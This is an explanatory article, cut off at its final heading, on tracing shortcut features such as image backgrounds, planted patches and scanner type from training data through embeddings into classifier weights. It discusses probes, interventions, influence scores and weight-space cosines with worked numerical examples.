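# Tracing shortcut features from training data through embeddings into model weights

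## What a shortcut is and what it means to trace one

Developers train an image classifier by showing it photographs labelled by class and adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. The labels do not specify which part of a photograph the classifier should use. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does. A classifier that detects grass will then score well on similar photographs but poorly on photographs of cows on a beach.

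Grass is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. The animal's shape is a core feature, which still predicts the label when the shortcut is absent or reversed. Many papers use the term "spurious feature" instead of "shortcut". Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat the two as near-synonyms, with "spurious" tending to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily. Tracing a shortcut means following it from the data, through the numbers the network uses to represent each input, into the trained weights, and finding out whether it affects the answer.

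Hermann and colleagues cite *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) for the term "shortcut." The 2020 paper used it to group several problems already known by other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his questioner's posture. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had sorted by location. Shape and location both fit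 the training pictures, so only a person who already knows what a star is would call sorting by location a mistake.

That makes a shortcut hard to define exactly, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a fairly clean one. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part supplies during training, but not in deployment. Whether grass counts as spurious therefore depends on where the classifier will be used. Training-set statistics can't replace a definition. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much information various features carry about the label in RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, and found surface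 visual features about as informative as facial expressions. Someone therefore has to decide what the task is about before looking for a shortcut.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and the worst group

Much of the research therefore uses datasets in which the cue is known in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced one of them, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They labelled photographs of seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and those of all other birds "landbird", then cut out each bird and placed it on a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, so the background can serve as a shortcut in place of the core feature, the bird itself.

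Bird and background together divide the 4,795 training images into four groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the four sizes, which the 95% rule assigns as follows:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with a shortcut that nobody put there deliberately. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the cue. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the data is 44% dark-haired women, 41% dark-haired men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. Gender is therefore a more reliable cue for men, who are almost all dark-haired, than for women, about a quarter of whom are blond.

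Average accuracy hides the damage such a cue can do. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the standard way, and its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of that set, so a network could misclassify every one of them and lose only about a point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore computed accuracy separately for each group and took the lowest, the worst-group accuracy, which was 60.0%. On CelebA, the average was 94.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Both networks had classified their training images almost perfectly, including those in rare groups, which means that the Waterbirds network had in effect memorised its 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning from them how to classify new ones.

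Worst-group accuracy depends on whether someone has identified the right groups and on which examples those groups contain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which still uses both datasets, includes tests where the make-up of the minority group changes between training and testing. The worst-group accuracy of one earlier training method fell by about 35% under such a change.

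### From the picture to the score

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it using its weights and passes the result on. The list that represents an input at a given layer is the input's embedding at that layer. When no layer is named, "embedding" means the last such list before classification, written z = f(x), where x is the picture and f is everything the network does up to that point.

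The classification head is the final linear layer, which computes Wz + b from the embedding z. The matrix W has a row of weights for each class, and b has a constant for each. A class's score is the sum of the embedding's numbers, each multiplied by its weight, plus the constant. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

A shortcut can pass from the training data through the embedding z into the head's weights W. For example, water is correlated with the label "waterbird" in the data. Because that correlation helps prediction, training can lead f to produce numbers that differ between water and land, and lead W to put weight on those numbers. But a cue that predicts the label in the data may barely affect z, or z may encode it and the head may give it a weight of zero.

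Some networks are transformers, which split an image into patches, or a text into word pieces, and keep a separate embedding for each position. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes how much to draw from each of the others and brings in a weighted mix of their information. (Attention heads are unrelated to classification heads.) CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption have nearby embeddings in a shared space. To classify a picture with CLIP, one compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". The phrase embeddings take the place of the rows of W in an ordinary classification head.

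In some papers, "weight space" means the space of all the network's parameters, while in others it means only the classification head, where each class has a single weight vector of the same length as z. A researcher who traces a cue only to the classification head has examined one layer and not the many layers that built the embedding.

To find out whether an embedding encodes a cue, researchers usually train a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its embeddings for many inputs and fit a linear classifier, often logistic regression, to predict the cue from them (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). If the probe can tell water from land on new images, the background is decodable. A probe that fails is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,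 2026).

### Two heads on one embedding

An invented example shows the difference between what a probe can find and what a model uses. The embedding has two coordinates. The bird coordinate is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background coordinate is 1 for water and −1 for land. With two classes, one score is enough, positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird", and b can be zero. Head A has the weights (3, 0), and head B has the weights (1, 2).

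| Picture | z | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 3 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | −3 | 1 |

The two heads return identical scores on pictures that follow the training pattern, so no test on such pictures could tell them apart. B is wrong on every picture that breaks the pattern. With the 95-to-5 split of Waterbirds, B would average 95% accuracy and have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

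A probe trained to detect the background reads the second coordinate and is right every time in both models, because they share the embedding. The background is therefore equally decodable in A, which ignores it, and in B, which fails because of it. The models differ only when the picture changes. When land replaces water behind the same waterbird, A's score stays at 3 while B's falls from 3 to −1. Reliance is the degree to which changing a feature changes the model's prediction, so B relies on the background and A does not.

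Real networks can resemble this toy. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on Waterbirds and scored each test picture whole, with only the bird, and with only the background. The bird and background scores added up to roughly the score of the whole picture, as they would under a head like B. They then kept the embedding and fitted a new head on a small set of held-out images with all four groups equally large. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and the same procedure raised it from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The embedding already held enough information about the bird, but the old head had given too much weight to the background.

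The repair lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by the training proportions, from 98.1% to 94.2%. When the background is correlated with the bird, it is evidence, and a classifier that ignores it loses some accuracy. Hermann and colleagues likewise note that in their synthetic data, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree when it is correlated with the core feature. They therefore count only reliance beyond that level as bias.

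An embedding may not always preserve the core feature this well. The Waterbirds network had first been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the small Waterbirds set, a new head reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. In the simple learning problem it analyses, the shortcut competes with the core feature during training and eventually suppresses it, which would leave little of the core feature for a new head to use.

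### Three questions about any shortcut

Tracing a shortcut requires finding out whether the cue is present in the model's embeddings, whether the model relies on it, and which part of the model carries it.

A probe can show that a feature is present in a network, but testing whether the network relies on it takes an intervention, a deliberate change to an input, an internal state or a weight, made to see what happens to the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) describes a network in which probes could both overstate and understate reliance. The network was a 12-layer image transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the internal states at those positions with states from a picture with a different count left the answer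 unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered much less of the count from the same positions, but the replacement did flip the answer. Huang and Chang tested one network on artificial images, using 20 pairs of pictures, so their result doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a probe alone can't establish reliance.

The shortcut's location is the least clear-cut of the three. The embedding supplies the cue and the head uses it. In the invented example, A and B differ only in the head, yet setting the background coordinate to zero in the embedding would fix B just as well as changing the head. A method that inspects only one of these parts will tend to place the shortcut there. Researchers have compared the directions of weight vectors, swapped internal states layer by layer and switched off single attention heads, and these methods may not locate the shortcut in the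 same place.

Weights alone can also mislead about the size of a feature's effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe that separates true from false statements inside a language model, and tests which of the model's internal features change its behaviour when removed. Removing features chosen using their activations flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often as removing those closest to the probe's weight vector. In Head B, for example, the background weight is twice the bird weight, but if the background coordinate had only ranged between −0.1 and 0.1, that weight could never have changed an answer.

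## Planted patches: from training examples to weights

Researchers can test a tracing method by planting a known cue in the training data. They add a mark such as a coloured square to some training images of one class, train a network, and check whether the method can trace the network's mistakes back to the square. When a network learns a cue from ordinary data, nobody knows for certain what the cue was, so there is nothing to check a trace against.

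Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, did this with sheep and cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, but not to the test images. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, to tell the two animals apart. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. To explain one such mistake, Bacha and George tried Grad-CAM, which produces a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of a picture that mattered most to the prediction. The map highlighted the sheep. No saliency map of that picture could have highlighted the square, because the picture didn't contain one.

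Another family of methods, called training data attribution, scores each training image by its influence on a given prediction but doesn't show which part of the image mattered. Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, combines the two by finding the influential training images and drawing the heat map on those. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

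### Estimating influence

The method starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on one example, and its gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight. A training step moves the weights a little way against the gradient. If a training image and a test image have gradients that point the same way, a step that reduces the loss on the first also reduces it on the second. Bacha and George therefore score each pair by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

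S = (g_test · g_train) / (|g_test| |g_train|)

Training images with positive scores are helpful, and those with negative scores are harmful, meaning that a further training step on them would make the test prediction worse. To find which pixels of a training image matter, they differentiate S with respect to each pixel. A pixel matters if changing it slightly would change S a lot. The raw maps are noisy, so they average the maps from several dozen copies of the image, each with random noise added.

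Ideally, we would measure how the prediction would have differed without the training image. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a documentation page for the quanda software library, lists several substitutes for this measurement. Some methods estimate the effect of deleting an example and retraining, some track how much each example reduced the loss during training, and others, including the cosine score, look for training examples that the model treats as similar to the test example.

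Influence functions, which estimate the effect of deletion, use the same two gradients but put the inverse of a matrix H between them:

I = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

H holds the second derivatives of the training loss. In a large network, calculating it requires a lot of computation and is often numerically unstable. When Bacha and George tried influence functions, the top-ranked training images were often outliers with little visible connection to the test image. The cosine score, which is roughly the influence function without H or the gradients' lengths, picked images that looked like the test image. Bacha and George count this resemblance in the score's favour, but a training image can look relevant without having affected the weights much. The score also uses only the finished network, so it describes a hypothetical next training step rather than the training that took place.

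They checked the maps with an intervention. They trained a small network on most of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and paired each of 50 test images with the 20 most helpful images from a held-out set. For each pair, they kept only the top-ranked pixels of the held-out image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, took one training step on the result and measured the change in loss on the test image. As a control, they repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

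| Pixels kept | Loss change, random pixels | Loss change, top-ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 |
| 40% | +0.050 | −0.052 |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The top-ranked pixels clearly beat random ones until about 60% of the image is in place, so the maps carry information about which pixels matter. But the top 10% helped twice as much as the top 20%, which is odd if the ranking is right, since the larger set includes the smaller. This may be because a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is a strange input, and part of what the network learns from it is about the mask. The sizes in the table are not the pixels' shares of the influence.

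### The patch on the dogs

The CIFAR-10 patch experiment varies how common the cue is. Bacha and George used three classes, dogs, ships and automobiles, and put a coloured square in the lower right corner of a share of the dog training images. They trained a new network from scratch for each of 17 shares from 0% to 100%. Then they added the same square to test images of ships, a class that never had it in training. A network that has learned to use the square to identify dogs should classify these ships as dogs.

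Bacha and George plot the results as curves and describe the trends without listing values. As the share of patched dogs rises, accuracy on patched ships drops quickly. Accuracy on dogs without the square also falls, but the network still recognises them until nearly all the training dogs have the square. This makes sense because, while a fair number of training dogs lack the square, the network still has to learn what a dog looks like. The square can therefore be enough for the answer "dog" without being necessary. Testing only dogs without the square would have missed the shortcut over most of the range.

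To test whether the maps highlighted the square, they took five patched ships at each share of patched dogs, looked up the ten most harmful training images for each ship, and computed the fraction of the top-ranked tenth of pixels that lay inside the square. That fraction rose with the share of patched dogs. Each point on the curve is based on 50 maps from one trained network, and the highest possible fraction depends on the size of the square. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so an 8-by-8 square, for example, could hold at most 64 of the top 102.

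*EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a more general problem with scoring maps against a planted trigger. A map can alert a person to the trigger without matching it exactly, and even a map that highlights one pixel of the trigger would beat a blank image. The fraction inside the square is a reasonable check that the method works, but it doesn't measure whether someone who didn't know about the square would have noticed it.

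### A corner of the first layer

These maps end at the training pixels, but Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) had already followed a planted cue in the other direction, into the weights. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, they tested how few examples a network needs to learn a cue. They added a fixed pattern to a handful of training images from one class, in MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and two other image collections. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set threshold (0.1 for MNIST).

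One to three examples were enough to raise this count significantly when the pattern was strong random noise covering the whole image. Accuracy on unaltered test images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the MNIST networks, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the planted patterns.

To examine the weights, Yang and colleagues used a network without convolutions, in which every pixel has its own weight to every neuron of the first hidden layer. They planted a small pattern in the top left corner of the digits, trained with 0, 10, 100 and 2,000 planted examples, and plotted each pixel's largest outgoing weight. The corner of the plot was blank with no planted examples and darkened as their number grew, because its pixels had gained larger weights.

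This is about as direct a view of a shortcut in the weights as one can get, but MNIST makes it unusually easy. The corners of the digit images are normally black, so their input values are zero and the weights on them receive no gradient from unmodified images. Anything that appears in those weights must come from the planted pattern. In a photograph, every corner contains something, so the weights on it would also encode other features. The plots show only the first layer, not what later layers do with the pattern. The evidence that the networks relied on such patterns comes from adding them to test images.

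Yang and colleagues also tried to undo the learning, using an influence-function method that estimates the effect of deleting a group of examples. The method was not effective, even though they knew which examples they had planted. An influence estimate can thus be accurate enough to rank training images but too rough to calculate what the network would have been without them.

### How the cue gets into the weights

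Yang and colleagues compared finished networks, but later work has followed the weights during training. The most complete account so far is *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar, published in June 2026. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, repeats the small step described above on one batch of examples after another.

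In LaBonte and Muthukumar's set-up, an input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, exclusive-or (XOR), is the core feature, and neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in a share p of the training examples (the majority) and is the opposite of the label in the rest (the minority). The remaining numbers are noise.

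The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a · max(0, w · x), where w is its list of input weights and a is its output weight. The network's score is the average of the neurons' outputs. Since the shortcut is a single input, we know in advance that it corresponds to w₃, the third input weight of each neuron.

Training begins with small random weights. A neuron with a positive a raises the score, which is more often right when x₃ is +1, so training pushes its w₃ upwards. A neuron with a negative a gets the opposite push. Within a very short time, w₃ and a have the same sign in every neuron. From then on the two reinforce each other, and in each step w₃ grows by roughly

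η (|w₃| + θ)

where η is the step size and θ the size of the initial weights. Growth in proportion to current size is exponential growth. The XOR part of the weights also grows in proportion to its size, but the constant term that gets it started is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. So the shortcut wins the first stage through a head start, and nothing is yet holding XOR back.

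That changes once w₃ is large. Each example affects the weights in proportion to the network's remaining error on it. The shortcut already gives the right answer on majority examples, with growing confidence, so their effect shrinks exponentially. These examples also obey the XOR rule, but with so little error left, they contribute little to learning it. A neuron can also learn XOR only from inputs close to the threshold at which it switches on, where the first two numbers can determine whether it does. As w₃ grows, x₃ alone determines this for more and more inputs. Minority examples still push the weights strongly towards XOR, but there may be too few of them.

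For large d, with high probability, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. The theorem assumes small initial weights, large batches, a network width within certain bounds, and fresh examples at every step. Its most restrictive assumption is that the minority share, 1 − p, shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d.

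Waterbirds, with its fixed 5% of birds on the wrong background, falls outside that assumption. Training on it also reuses the same images many times. For a fixed minority, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron, and these come out differently. The shortcut's growth in each step is then roughly

η w₃ (p − c)

where c is the confidence that the network places in the shortcut. Growth stops when confidence matches the shortcut's actual reliability. If training overshoots that point, w₃ shrinks, and XOR gets its chance. In a simulation with 100 inputs and ten neurons, several neurons took up XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

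### Simple cues and harder features

XOR with a one-number shortcut is a single pairing of a harder feature with an easier one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already varied the difficulty of both. Many of their features were parities, products of several inputs of +1 or −1, which become much harder to learn as the number of inputs grows. XOR is a parity of two inputs, apart from a change of sign. In one of their main experiments the shortcut was a parity of four inputs and the core feature a parity of ten. (They write λ for the share of examples in which shortcut and label agree, while LaBonte and Muthukumar use λ for the share in which they disagree. Here p is the share that agree in both cases.)

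The core feature took longer to learn when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed it down. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for the delay, which assumes that one part of the network has already learned to use the shortcut as well as possible. If majority examples make up a fraction p of the data, that part gives the right answer a probability of p on them, leaving an error of 1 − p. On minority examples the error is p. The average error left to drive learning of the core feature is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). Without a shortcut, the error would start at one half on every example, so the shortcut reduces the training signal for the core feature to 4p(1 − p) of its normal size. This is 36% at p = 0.9, 19% at 0.95, and only 4% at 0.99.

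LaBonte and Muthukumar's one-neuron calculation contains the same term, 2p(1 − p), multiplied by log(p/(1 − p)). By their formula, XOR grows about a third as fast with a 1% minority as with a 5% one. Qiu and colleagues found that the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at p = 0.99. But they trained for longer and kept the minority share fixed, so their result resembles the simulations and doesn't contradict the theorem.

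Qiu and colleagues also found that learning the core feature did not remove a reliable shortcut. Separate groups of neurons carried the two features, and the shortcut's neurons kept their weights, including those in the final layer. The shortcut faded only when the correlation was weak, with p around 0.6. Finding shortcut neurons therefore doesn't show that a network fails on minority examples. The separation helps explain why Kirichenko and colleagues' new classification heads worked so well. In Qiu and colleagues' networks, retraining the head on balanced data mainly reduced the weights on the shortcut's neurons.

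Networks also don't always learn the shortcut first. With "staircase" functions, in which learning the simple terms helps with the harder ones, the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. Several repair methods stop training early and treat the examples the network still gets wrong as the minority. This worked when the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature. But on the staircase data and on an image dataset with a harder shortcut, the overlap between the selected examples and the real minority stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

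### Cues that nobody planted

The researcher knows what the planted cues in these studies are, they look the same every time, and most sit in one place. In the two theoretical set-ups, the shortcut and the core feature share no inputs, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in real data. In the photographs of cows on grass, no set of inputs belongs to the grass alone, so there is no weight like w₃ to look up. For image networks, Qiu and colleagues had to use an indirect method. They trained one new head to predict the shortcut and another to predict the core feature, and found that the two heads relied on mostly different neurons.

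Fast learning seems to carry over to some natural cues. Yang and colleagues ran nine trials on NICO++, a set of photographs labelled with both an object and a context, such as autumn or water. In each trial they removed one context from the training data, then put back a few images of it that all showed the same class of object. In five of the nine trials, ten such images were enough to make the network significantly more likely to assign other objects in that context to that class. This mixed result fits their simplified linear model, which learns a rare cue abruptly when the cue's signal is strong compared with the random variation around it. A natural context such as autumn varies from one photograph to the next, unlike a pasted square.

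Localisation is harder to confirm for an ordinary mistake than for the red square, where Bacha and George knew the answer in advance. They also applied their method to a sheep that a network had classified as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian and a picture containing both a dog and a sheep, and in the second the map highlighted the dog. That explanation is believable, but they don't report retraining without those images to see whether the mistake went away.

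A heat map also works best for a cue that occupies a compact region. Yang and colleagues found that networks generally learned noise spread over the whole image more readily than a small mark, and a heat map can't highlight a particular region for such noise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most work with attribution maps for analysing one image at a time and assuming that a person can see the cue. The paper's method divides every image into regions, ranks them by average importance over the whole dataset, and compares the rankings across three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute itself. The method doesn't depend on any single image, but someone still has to name the attribute first.

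The training data doesn't determine what ends up in the weights, either. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes chest X-rays with planted watermarks. A conventional image network trained on them seemed to use only the watermark when one was present. A CLIP model produced much the same saliency maps with or without it. So even a complete record of which training images had the watermark would not have been enough to predict which network would depend on it.

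## Scanner type in a fetal ultrasound classifier

Medical images also contain cues that nobody added and that experts can't see, unlike the watermarks in those chest X-rays. Hospitals store each scan with metadata, such as the patient's age and the scanner model, and a network can often predict these facts from the pixels alone.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays, the networks' AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, even on datasets they had not trained on. Radiologists generally can't do this, and Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the networks used. Body-mass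 index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. In most cases one ninth of an X-ray worked almost as well as the whole image, so a developer could not remove the cue by masking part of it.

Gichoya and colleagues also froze a network trained to detect disease and found that a new final layer could predict race from its embeddings. They concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) objected that this test, which is a linear probe, can't show whether a network uses race. They gave an example with colours and shapes. In a numerical version of it, a network sorts pictures by colour using the sum of two features, x₁ + x₂, while shape depends on the difference, x₁ − x₂. A probe can recover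 the shape perfectly from these features, although shape has no effect on the colour score.

Unequal results across patient groups don't show whether a classifier uses a shortcut either. On one chest X-ray dataset, Glocker and colleagues' network wrongly labeled 23% of the Black patients who had a finding as "no finding", against a target of 20% for all patients. The figure fell to 20% when the researchers resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease frequency. For fluid around the lungs, resampling removed only part of the gap.

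*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* later repeated the frozen-network test on eye and skin images and again found demographic information in the final embeddings. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tested whether models that encode an attribute more strongly also give less equal results across patient groups. A probe can also pick up something other than the attribute it was trained to predict. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* predicted race from ultrasound videos of the heart and concluded that the networks were detecting confounders, other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

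### Comparing two sets of weights

In the example with colours and shapes, the colour head has the weights (1, 1) and the shape probe has the weights (1, −1). These vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the two tasks used the same direction, the cosine would be 1. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (Wong, Pegios and colleagues, 2026) uses this cosine to judge whether a medical network relies on metadata. It compares the weights of two tasks, whereas other researchers look for nameable concepts in the weights of a single head. "Weight space" here means only the final linear layer.

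They first train a network for the medical task. Then they freeze the encoder (everything before the head) and train a probe on its embeddings to predict a metadata attribute such as the scanner. The next step is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training embeddings vary most. They keep enough of these directions to account for 99% of the variance, and never fewer than 50. With the chosen directions as the rows of a matrix P, they project the weights of the head and of the probe in the same way:

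W′ = W Pᵀ

Finally, they compare each class of the medical task with each class of the metadata attribute. If w′ᵢ is the projected weight vector for, say, "abdomen" and v′ⱼ the one for a particular scanner, the cosine is

cos(i, j) = (w′ᵢ · v′ⱼ) / (|w′ᵢ| |v′ⱼ|)

Wong and colleagues used ResNet-50 in their main experiments. Its embeddings have 2,048 numbers and hardly vary along many directions. Weights along these directions have almost no effect on any score but can still change the cosine. When they varied how many directions they kept, the cosine was unstable across training runs with very few directions and slightly lower with nearly all of them.

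The projection solves only part of this problem, because the cosine counts every remaining direction equally. A direction that accounts for a tenth of the variance affects the cosine as much as one that accounts for a thousandth, although a weight of the same size on the second changes the scores much less.

### Four views of a fetus, three scanners

The main dataset in the 2025 preprint of *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* consists of ultrasound images of four standard fetal views, or planes: head, abdomen, femur and thorax. A ResNet-50 trained to classify the plane was 95.8% accurate. A probe on its frozen embeddings identified the scanner with 76.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 91.4, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A network trained from the start to recognise the scanner reached 97.6% accuracy, so training on planes had made the scanner harder, but not impossible, to identify from the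 embeddings. Probes for gestational age and hospital had AUROCs of 80.0 and 77.0, while those for smoking and the mother's age did little better than chance.

The cosines between the plane weights and the scanner weights were nevertheless consistently low. They stayed low when Wong and colleagues trained one encoder to predict the plane and all the metadata together, in a multi-task network whose scanner head was right 96.9% of the time. Wong and colleagues conclude that the classifier does not use the scanner information in its embeddings.

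To check that the cosine would rise if a network did take the shortcut, they discarded images to make two smaller datasets. The balanced one has 300 images of each plane from each scanner. In the biased one, most images of each plane come from a single scanner. Each cell below gives the number of images from the Voluson S, V830 and E10, in that order, for the full and biased datasets.

| Plane | Full | Biased |
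|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 717 / 333 / 658 | 150 / 150 / 658 |
| Head | 1,018 / 805 / 888 | 150 / 700 / 150 |
| Femur | 760 / 315 / 533 | 700 / 150 / 150 |
| Thorax | 855 / 602 / 523 | 700 / 150 / 150 |

The cosines between plane and scanner stayed close to zero with balanced data and rose with biased data, most of all in the multi-task network. Wong and colleagues take this as proof that the method detects shortcuts.

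The low values on the full dataset are unsurprising given the counts. The fetal head is the most common plane on all three scanners, so someone who knew only the scanner would always guess "head" and do no better than someone who knew nothing. Learning this cue would therefore have helped a network little.

In the biased dataset, the scanner is a stronger cue but still a poor one. Femurs and thoraxes share a scanner, and the best rule based on the scanner alone would be right for only 52% of the images. The network trained on this dataset reached 98.3% accuracy, so it must have learned the anatomy. About 30% of the images break the usual pairing of plane and scanner. If the test images had the same mix, the network would have classified about 94% of these exceptions correctly even if all its errors were among them.

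Wong and colleagues don't report accuracy on the exceptions separately, so it is unknown how far the scanner changed any prediction. (The appendix also gives an AUROC of 75.0 for the plane beside accuracies of 99.0% and 98.3%, which is hard to reconcile, though an average that counted one of the four planes as zero would be 75.) The experiment shows that the cosine responds to a correlation in the training data. The cosine may rise because of a shortcut in the plane classifier or for another reason.

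### A false alarm and a miss

In an invented example, an embedding has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a thorax and −1 for a femur. The second is 1 for scanner X and −1 for scanner Y, plus random noise with a variance of 0.8. The anatomy head has weights (1, 0), so the scanner has no effect on its score.

If the data is balanced, a probe fitted by least squares to predict the scanner points along (0, 1), and its cosine with the anatomy head is 0. Now suppose that 80% of the images pair thoraxes with scanner X or femurs with scanner Y. The correlation between anatomy and scanner is then 0.6. Since the scanner coordinate is noisy, the anatomy becomes useful extra evidence about the scanner, and the probe gives it some weight. The least-squares weights w solve

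[1, 0.6; 0.6, 1.8] w = (0.6, 1)

where the matrix on the left holds the variances and covariances of the two coordinates, and the vector on the right holds their covariances with the scanner. The solution is about (0.33, 0.44), which points along (0.6, 0.8). The cosine has risen from 0 to 0.6 although the anatomy head is exactly the same and still ignores the scanner.

Wong and colleagues concede that a high cosine doesn't show whether the network uses the scanner to predict the plane or whether the plane is a good predictor of the scanner. This undercuts their next claim, that a high value reliably indicates shortcut learning. One remedy would be to train the network on biased data as before, but fit the scanner probe on balanced images. In the example, the probe would return to (0, 1) and the cosine to 0.

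The cosine can also miss a cue that does move the score. Keep the anatomy head (1, 0), but suppose that switching from scanner Y to scanner X now shifts the embedding by (1, 2). Among images from the same scanner, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The best linear probe for telling the scanners apart points along the inverse of the within-scanner covariance matrix times the shift:

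[1, 0.5; 0.5, 1]⁻¹ (1, 2) = (0, 2)

The probe gives the first coordinate no weight, even though the scanner changes it. The two coordinates are correlated, so an image whose second coordinate is higher by 2 would on average have a first coordinate higher by 1 even with the same scanner. The first coordinate therefore adds no information about the scanner once the second is known. The probe's cosine with the anatomy head is 0, but switching the scanner still moves the anatomy score by 1, which is one standard deviation of the score among images from one scanner.

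| Invented case | Shift when the scanner changes | Scanner probe | Cosine with (1, 0) | Change in anatomy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Biased data | (0, 2) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Correlated coordinates | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

A probe's weights describe the best way to read an attribute from the embedding, but the classifier's reliance on that attribute depends on how the embedding moves when the attribute changes. Comparing the anatomy head with the shift (1, 2) instead of the probe would give a cosine of 0.45 and reveal the reliance that the probe missed. With real images, a researcher could estimate the shift by comparing the average embedding for each scanner, separately for each plane. Comparing the average anatomy scores would be even simpler and requires no probe.

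### What counts as a high cosine

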